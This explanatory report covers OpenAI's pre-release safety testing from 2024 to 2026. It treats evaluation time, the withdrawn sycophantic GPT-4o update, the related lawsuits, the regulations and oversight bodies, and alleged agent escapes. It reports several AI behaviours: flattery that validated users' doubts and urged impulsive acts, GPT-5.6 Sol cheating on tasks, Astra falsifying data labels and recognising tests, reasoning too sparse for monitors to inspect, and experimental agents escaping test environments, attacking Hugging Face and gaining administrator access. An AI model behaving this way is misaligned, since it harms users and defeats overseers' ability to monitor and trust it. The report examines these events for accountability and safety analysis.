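METR also had to test earlier checkpoints of o3, and such versions may not always match the final model closely. In OpenAI's own tests of o1-preview, a near-final version solved 2.5% of professional-level hacking challenges, and the final version solved 7.3%. OpenAI called the improvement "nontrivial" but still rated the model low risk for cybersecurity. A change of that size would matter more for a model close to the threshold for a higher risk rating.

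### What more time might have changed

METR did not see a longer testing window as the main remedy. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), published three months before o3's release, argues that pre-launch testing suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can cause harm before its release, because somebody could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals while the company uses it for its own research. Testing in the last weeks before a launch comes too late to prevent any of these harms.

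METR wanted companies to test models before using them widely in-house, forecast what their next models would be able to do, and secure a model against theft before building a more powerful one. It also called for more disclosure and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still considered testing before launches "likely a necessary measure", but in its report on o3, which The Decoder quotes, it repeated that such testing "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". By the end of 2025, METR was moving towards broader assessments. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes combining capability tests with evidence of real-world effects and information requested from the companies.

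METR's argument is convincing about risks inside a company, but there is still a case for more testing time before a launch. Releasing a model to millions of people creates its own risks, and OpenAI's rules require a decision at launch.

With more time, testers would probably have given higher estimates of o3's abilities and learned more about how often it deceived people. METR could also have repeated its tests on the launch version. But further evidence of deception would probably not have stopped the release. OpenAI already had Apollo's and METR's findings, and deception was not one of the three categories in which a high rating triggered stricter requirements.

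A longer search might also have found something new. GPT-4's testers needed two months, according to TechBriefly, which is about four times as long as METR spent on o3.

A few more weeks of testing could most easily have changed o3's rating in biology. OpenAI wrote in the system card that several of its evaluations showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, a capability that would have put them over the high threshold. On a multiple-choice test of obscure laboratory knowledge, o3 beat the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, which was 63%, but did not beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. With margins this narrow, better elicitation might have moved the model into the high category.

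OpenAI would then have had to produce a report on its safeguards. This might have made little practical difference, because OpenAI had already added protections against biological misuse, and the launch candidates consistently refused to help with operational planning in one of its main biology tests. Independent results would have been the best check on such a close judgment. Both government institutes had access to o3 for biological testing, but OpenAI did not include their findings with those of METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs.

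## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and the court cases, 2025 to 2026

On 25 April 2025, nine days after releasing o3, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, explained how the fault had got through the company's review. It said that OpenAI had lacked a relevant test and had given little weight to its own testers' unease, but it did not mention any shortage of time.

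The updated model's sycophancy went beyond flattery in ways that could harm users. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How the update passed its review

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff had the model answer prompts, rated the answers and trained it to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combined several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

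The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so this signal probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

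The company described four main checks on a model before an update of this kind:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of prompts, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some thought it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy |
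| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
| User trial | A small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI adds red teaming and tests for catastrophic risks for models that may be among its most advanced. It did not say whether the April update went through either.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings from users, and the user trial then judged it partly by the same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in such a trial, and a longer trial would only have measured the same misleading result more precisely.

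The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against good scores. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision to launch the update is understandable, since any large change to a chatbot will feel off to somebody. OpenAI described the choice as launching the update or withholding it, but it could also have postponed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers. The extra time would have been useful, though no one is known to have asked for it.

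The episode is awkward for OpenAI's case for automated testing, which it had made earlier that month when defending the shorter tests of its new models. The people who had doubts about the update were right, even though the numbers were reassuring. This shows that a model can pass every test and still have a fault that none of them covers. It doesn't show that automated tests of, say, biological knowledge are unreliable, because those questions have correct answers that staff can check in advance.

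OpenAI also had time to write the missing test. In August 2024 it promised to study emotional reliance. Eight months later it was researching this and the model's mirroring of users, but it acknowledged that neither line of research had become part of its launch process.

### The withdrawal and the promised changes

OpenAI noticed the fault within two days of releasing the update. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

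In line with its doctrine of iterative deployment, OpenAI learned something from the release that its review had missed. It had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, so the people it learned from did not know they were taking part in a test.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions even if user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates and their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch.

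In principle, the promise about testers' impressions gave staff more influence than the Preparedness Framework, which required a high score to stop a release. But OpenAI did not say how long the hands-on testing should last or who would decide whether an impression was serious enough, and a tester with a vague worry still had to persuade someone else to wait.

### The Raine family's complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on 11 April after months of conversations with GPT-4o. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

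In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, the Raines say OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the date to 13 May after learning of Google's event. They say that to meet the new date, "according to reports", the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. When safety staff demanded more time for red teaming, the Raines allege, Altman "personally overruled them".

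An OpenAI representative confirmed the one-week period only for the tests of catastrophic risks. The red teaming took months, so the Raines overstate the cut when they say the whole safety review shrank to a week.

The allegation about Altman has much less support. The Raines do not cite a document, a witness or an article for it. They state at the start of the complaint that they allege everything outside their own experience "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. In the closest published account, from Fortune's anonymous source, Mira Murati, not Altman, refused the extra time.

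Altman may well have been responsible for her answer, since Karen Hao names him as one of the two people who set the schedule. But he could have set the date without hearing the safety staff's objections, and the Raines would need evidence that he heard and rejected them.

The Raines also quote William Saunders's remark about rushed safety work in their account of the launch, though he had left OpenAI before it.

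Proof that OpenAI rushed the testing would not by itself connect the testing to Adam's death. With more weeks of testing for catastrophic risks, OpenAI would still have learned very little about how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, so he probably talked to later versions of the model than the one the team tested in May 2024.

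The Raines' claims include strict product liability and negligence. For strict liability, they have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, regardless of how carefully OpenAI tested it. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so a launch date that left too little time for tests would be relevant to that claim.

### New evidence in the complaint

The Raines do go beyond the press reports of 2024 in two places, and both times they use documents that OpenAI published itself.

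One is the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a later model. The Raines infer from it that OpenAI had scored GPT-4o on its answers to single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% in the category covering instructions for self-harm, but 73.5% on a newer test that required it to respond safely over several rounds of conversation. OpenAI also wrote on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

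The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the newer test may have contained harder questions as well as longer conversations. Some of GPT-4o's red teamers also held live conversations with it, so OpenAI did not rely only on single questions. But people mostly use a chatbot for conversations, and a perfect score on isolated questions gave a false picture of how safe the model was.

This is better evidence of poor testing than anything in the complaint about the launch date, but it is mainly evidence that OpenAI used the wrong test. A test of several rounds runs quickly once somebody has written it. A team with more than a week might have thought to write one, but OpenAI's staff also missed the April 2025 fault, when they had no reported deadline.

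The other new evidence concerns the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. Under guidelines from July 2022, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was to give people room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and was not to "change or quit the conversation".

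The Raines describe this as the removal of a rule against discussing suicide at all. The older text seems narrower, because someone who says they are in despair is not necessarily asking for content that promotes self-harm. A flat refusal might also leave such a person worse off. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, made the more persuasive argument to TIME that the new rules conflicted, because the model had to keep the conversation going but must not encourage or enable self-harm.

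The Raines claim that the hurried launch forced OpenAI to write these contradictory rules. The dates are consistent with this, but the complaint contains no evidence that anyone cut short the work on the Model Spec to meet the deadline.

The family's lawyers shifted their emphasis away from testing. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a news alert about the amended complaint, they recalled their original allegation that OpenAI had rushed the model out without adequate tests, but called the policy documents "more damning". They now accused the company of intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference.

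The Raines also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the update it withdrew in April 2025, which cannot have affected Adam because its release began 13 days after his death. The company's remark that its staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while is more useful to the family, because it suggests that OpenAI knew of the risk in earlier versions.

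According to Mashable, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was "deeply saddened" by Adam's death and that its safeguards may degrade in long conversations. After the Raines amended their complaint, the company declined to discuss the specifics of the case but said it continuously refined its systems to protect users better, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. OpenAI did not address the allegation about Altman in either statement.

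### The later private suits and Florida's

On 6 November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly "let's remember who did what") summarises an Associated Press report on the suits. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was studying the filings.

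The reported internal warnings would be important if the plaintiffs could produce them. The Post and Fortune described only internal concerns about time, procedure and catastrophic risk in the period before GPT-4o's launch. A warning about manipulation would show that staff had seen the danger at issue in the suits.

Other plaintiffs make the allegation about testing in nearly the same words. Allan Brooks, who says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions, accuses OpenAI and Altman of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, uses the same phrase in his own *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). Two suits from June 2026, the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeat the claims that safety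 testing was cut to a single week and that Altman personally overruled his safety team.

The repetition makes the claim look better supported than it is. Lawyers often reuse passages from related cases, so five complaints with the same allegation can all come from one source or have no source at all.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they violated the state's consumer protection law and created a public nuisance. The state wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) closely follows the Raines' account of the launch, including the words "personally overruled them". The nearest footnote cites a Futurism article from July 2024, published a day after the Post's report. In another footnote, the state attributes the departures of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to the rushed review, though Leike's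 own public explanation was broader.

The table compares the main allegations about GPT-4o in the Raine and Florida complaints with what was already public.

| Allegation | Support in the complaints | Earlier accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week | The Raines cite "reports"; Florida gives no source for the figure | OpenAI's representative confirmed a week for the catastrophic-risk tests |
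| Altman moved the launch ahead of Google's event | None | Fortune's sources said OpenAI chose the date because of Google; Hao wrote that Altman and Brockman set the schedule |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | None that names him | One anonymous source said Murati refused |
| OpenAI planned the party before it knew the model was safe | A quotation from 2024 press reports | The same quotation, in the Post |
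| OpenAI measured self-harm risk with single questions | The GPT-5 system card, in the Raines' complaint | None in the 2024 reports |
| OpenAI loosened its self-harm rules just before the launch | Its own guidelines and Model Spec, in the Raines' complaint | None in the 2024 reports |

The plaintiffs have added accusations about the length of the tests and Altman's part in it, but no documents. That may change if the cases advance, because each side can normally demand the other's internal records before a trial. Emails from the spring of 2024 could show whether staff asked for more time, whom they asked and what answer they got.

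### The state suits of October 2026

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and hired the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. As part of their argument that the company knew better, they say it rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers. The alleged habit spans several years, so the states could prove it without showing that GPT-4o's week of testing was the worst case. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests AI agents, which are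 programs that act on their own.

The states' suits could affect future launches more directly than the private suits. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would require OpenAI to demonstrate safety before going ahead, a requirement its safety staff have never had the authority to impose on their own.

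OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In the statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it conceded that no system could be perfect and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. These protections are relevant to children's safety now, but they aren't evidence against the charge that OpenAI released earlier models without enough testing.

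Texas also sued the company and Altman that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In November, California's attorney general filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over a different matter, a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents.

誰が何をしたか覚えていよう listed the Raines' suit, the seven suits of November 2025 and the eight state suits as ongoing in early November 2026. California's courts had by then combined many of the private cases into one coordinated proceeding, and Bernard and Hendrix counted Florida's suit among those still to be heard. The allegations about Altman therefore remained unproven.

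### Sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman

Witnesses did testify about OpenAI's safety reviews in another case. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, xAI, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the role of safety in the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to an Associated Press report carried in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). The lawyers were to address only whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Evidence about a skipped review could be relevant to that question, but the trial was poorly suited to establishing how long any model's tests had lasted or whether they were good enough.

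Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, gave the most specific evidence about a review. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means future AI that would match or surpass people at most tasks. Campbell testified on 7 May that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think this version was a great risk in itself, but wanted the company to set strong precedents and follow its procedures reliably while the stakes were still low.

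Her objection resembles that of the employees who expected GPT-4o to pass its tests but disliked how OpenAI treated the procedure. She also supports the New Yorker's report of the episode as a named witness under oath. Her testimony is evidence that a company could bypass the board, but because it concerns GPT-4 and a decision by Microsoft, it is not evidence of what happened in the spring of 2024.

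OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She also accepted that building AGI would probably take a great deal of money. Neither concession contradicts her account of the missed review.

Tasha McCauley, a member of the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, testified that the directors had not trusted the information they were getting. The release in India was among the events that had worried them. Her testimony shows that a board with the power to stop a launch may not use it if nobody tells the directors about a missed review. But OpenAI had a different board by the time of GPT-4o.

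Florida's complaint contains two similar stories about Altman from the New Yorker. In the first, from December 2022, he assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, but they asked for proof and learned that it had not approved all of them. In the second, from 2023, he cited legal advice in telling another executive that a new model did not need a safety review. When asked about this, OpenAI's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If accurate, the second story comes closer than anything in the GPT-4o record to showing Altman personally trying to avoid a review, though it dates from the year before GPT-4o's launch.

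Murati's evidence could have been the most valuable on GPT-4o, because she was the executive the safety teams reportedly asked for more time. The court played her recorded testimony on 6 May. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that Altman had created chaos, been deceptive at times, told different people opposite things, and undermined her in her job. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify his dismissal more fully.

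Michael Lines's complaint, filed the following month, puts her words about Altman close to the allegation that he rushed GPT-4o's tests. In the published account of her testimony, she was talking about how Altman dealt with his executives, but a reader of the complaint could easily take her words as a comment on the launch. If Altman did tell colleagues different things, that would make it easier to believe that he misled people about safety reviews, but it would not show what he said about the tests in May 2024.

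Altman testified on 12 May. He rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity", and argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner to attack his credibility. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he replied, as quoted in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The report does not mention GPT-4o's tests or any request by safety staff for more time.

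Closing arguments were due on 14 May. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI's founders had kept their promises to a charity, so its verdict could not settle whether a week was long enough to test GPT-4o. Musk had asked for Altman's removal from the board and for OpenAI's return to a nonprofit structure. Altman was still chief executive when Texas sued in October, and a for-profit OpenAI company was among the defendants when California sued in November.

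## Testing time and the power to stop a launch since o3

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than four months after o3. According to OpenAI, METR's work on the new model spanned three weeks, compared with 15 days for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI also gave METR more access, letting it read some of the model's written reasoning and providing background information about the model's training. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the extra access and better methods made this evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

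Testers' access to later models was uneven. The table shows what OpenAI or the testers reported. A dash marks a missing detail but does not mean that OpenAI kept it secret.

| Model | Outside tester | Time | Version tested | What else the tester saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | GPT-5 Thinking, checkpoint — | Some reasoning; background information from OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | Apollo Research | — | GPT-5 Thinking and a "helpful-only" version | Limited access to reasoning |
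| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 1 week, 80 hours of work | Model with its safeguards | — |
| GPT-5 | 19 biology red teamers | 10 days, about 380 hours of work | GPT-5 Thinking | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Two checkpoints, the second considered final | Some reasoning; answers to a checklist |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | — | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Raw reasoning; reports of incidents inside OpenAI |
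| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final version | Reasoning, on two of the days |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | "Limited", no figure | — | Reasoning in at least some tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | — | — | — | — |

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation reports on OpenAI models between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, or on any version of Astra. METR notes that system cards contain further discussion of its work, so it may still have had access to those models.

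### What the testers could do with their time

Reading GPT-5's reasoning helped METR look for sandbagging, which it might have missed in o3. An automatic monitor checked 789 attempts and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR also asked OpenAI whether training had given the model a reason to disguise its reasoning, and whether the company knew of evidence that contradicted METR's results. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward", partly because of OpenAI's answers.

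The biology red teamers spent an average of 20 hours each on GPT-5 over ten days. GPT-4's outside experts had each spent 10 to 40 hours over several months. In its ten days, the GPT-5 group reported 46 possible ways around the model's safeguards. OpenAI judged that only three produced information of practical use for making a weapon, and that another safeguard would have blocked all three.

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, shows that total access time can be a misleading measure of testing time. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after the warning, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19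 November. It therefore had two weeks of access but at most a week to produce its main results, including about two days before it sent the preliminary report.

METR used the earlier days to study failures by the first checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks, some of which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model did not have. Excluding them raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR did not finish a like-for-like comparison of different agent programs, but thought a better program was unlikely to change its conclusion that the model posed little additional risk. It also relied on OpenAI's answers to its checklist without independently verifying them.

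Cheating was probably a bigger obstacle than time in the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual agent program. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Another week with the same tasks would probably have left much of this uncertainty unresolved.

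METR's fuller access also gave OpenAI more control over what METR could publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's reports on Codex-Max and Sol. METR understood that the review was only for confidential information, and said it had changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

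The shortest testing time in the table is the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast access that let Apollo run thousands of tests. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo could find such a rare behaviour in three days only because it ran so many attempts.

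Despite the large number of attempts, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. It cited the short testing period and signs in Astra's reasoning that the model recognised a test, which appeared in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Other models pose the same difficulty. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, whose work METR's *Notes* summarises, found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment from tests of ability, and often notice that a scenario looks fake.

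The UK AI Security Institute also reported limited time with Astra, and could not finish testing how well people could monitor the model when it worked as an agent. It found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take people 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol. A model that needs less written reasoning gives monitors less to inspect, and the unfinished tests might have shown how much this mattered in practice. OpenAI ran its own monitoring tests, but the institute's would have been an independent check on a weakness that OpenAI considered serious.

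### Delays and who caused them

OpenAI has delayed several releases since o3. On 12 July 2025 Altman announced that the company was postponing an open-weight model planned for the following week because it needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025), this was the second delay that summer. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn it after finding a fault. Altman did not say whether safety staff had asked for the extra time.

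OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and that testing would continue before a broader release. It had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and used more than 700,000 GPU-hours for automated attacks. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term measure but opposed making this kind of government access standard, because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

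The clearest case of a test result slowing a launch was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a "critical" cybersecurity rating for the model, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Staff had seen strong results over the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

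OpenAI had also been dealing with an attack that its experimental agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company restarted a large run on 28 August, and that Astra did meet the critical threshold but now had sufficient safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

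That was 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not given a release date before the slowdown, so the exact length of the delay is unknown. Even with a delay of several weeks, Apollo, an outside tester, had only three days with a near-final version. OpenAI spent much of the added time building safeguards and moving work to more secure systems.

The Astra case shows that the framework can affect a schedule when a score is high enough. A critical rating triggers requirements during development as well as before release, so staff with that result do not have to persuade an executive that they need more time. The three posts about the slowdown mention no staff request for a delay. Safety staff who only suspect that a test has missed something have no comparable rule.

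A second possible example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in the autumn of 2026 after its researchers raised concerns. The published accounts are about the model's behaviour in tests, not a shortage of testing time. They show that staff influenced a release by reporting bad test results, but not what would have happened if staff had asked for another month of testing before finding any problems.

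The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, the fourth safety-focused team to disappear in roughly two years. Other staff evidently took over the evaluations, since Astra received a rating. But the Preparedness team is no longer there to argue for its own testing timetable, as its representative did before GPT-4o's launch.

### The EU, California and New York rules

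The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with testing time most directly of the new rules. Published in July 2025, it is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI signed it. For models that could pose large-scale risks, signatories agree to give evaluation teams adequate time to design, correct, run and analyse their tests, and to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

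This is more useful than a promise to run a fixed list of tests because it also covers improving the tests and understanding the results. It is still a standard of adequacy, not a legal minimum that applies to every tester. A regulator could reasonably ask how three days met that standard for Apollo, though Apollo was only one of Astra's testers. Under the code, companies should also not retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities.

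California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum time for these assessments. It can hold OpenAI to the company's own rules, but those set no minimum testing time either.

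SB 53 more directly protects staff who speak up. Developers may not punish employees responsible for assessing the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Covered employees can therefore object with some legal protection to a launch they think is dangerously early, but the developer does not have to postpone the launch while it investigates.

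New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents but sets no minimum testing time. It has no whistleblower section comparable to California's, so employees must rely on other laws for protection.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Audits could make it harder for a company to call rushed testing complete, provided auditors could examine how the tests were run and not just confirm that a report existed. They would not give testers more time unless the rules set a minimum testing period.

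### The October 2025 agreement

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than any of these rules give staff. In October 2025 the company signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that cleared the way for its restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. The committee is part of the foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release.

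Under the last condition, the committee could halt a model that had scored low in a hurried test, but it would first have to learn that the test had been hurried. The agreement does not give individual testers the right to stop a launch.

If the committee still has the four members named in 2024, all of them except the chair, Zico Kolter, also sit on the for-profit company's board.

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which critics see as the main weakness of the agreement. The *OpenAI Report Card* argues that people with duties to investors cannot be expected to put the nonprofit's mission first. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026.

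OpenAI defends the structure by saying that the nonprofit remains in control and can appoint and remove the company's directors. The agreement also tries to limit the conflict by requiring directors to consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This legal constraint is difficult to enforce from outside because a director can sincerely believe that an early launch serves the mission, and can cite OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment in support.

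The agreement required the foundation to add a director from outside the company's board within a year. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests it was a response to public anger over OpenAI's safety record. Public anger may explain the timing, but Christiano's expertise could make it harder for management to present a weak evaluation as a strong one. He and Kolter have two of the 11 votes on the full board.

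The committee is still not publicly known to have used this power. OpenAI's three posts on the Astra slowdown attribute the decisions to the company and its framework and do not mention the committee.

### Harm before release

A committee that halted every doubtful launch would still not have prevented the harm at the centre of California's latest case against OpenAI. In November 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), he accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

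In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models under test reached the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

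Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government health databases, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint does not establish how serious most of these cases were, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to give his investigators detailed information about all of them. He makes his allegations "on information and belief".

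OpenAI had given its own account of the attack in August, before the suit. It acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or use of models with tools. It said it had since isolated risky work from the internet, expanded monitoring and set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

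In September OpenAI said its later tests showed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is relevant to the safety of those products, but it does not answer the main allegation, that OpenAI removed such safeguards while testing. Testers need unprotected versions to measure what a model can do, but such tests are dangerous if the model can escape the test environment.

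Longer testing before a launch makes the public safer only if the test environment is secure. Testers who spend three months instead of one week with an unrestricted model are more likely to find its dangerous abilities, but the model also has more opportunities to escape a badly secured environment.

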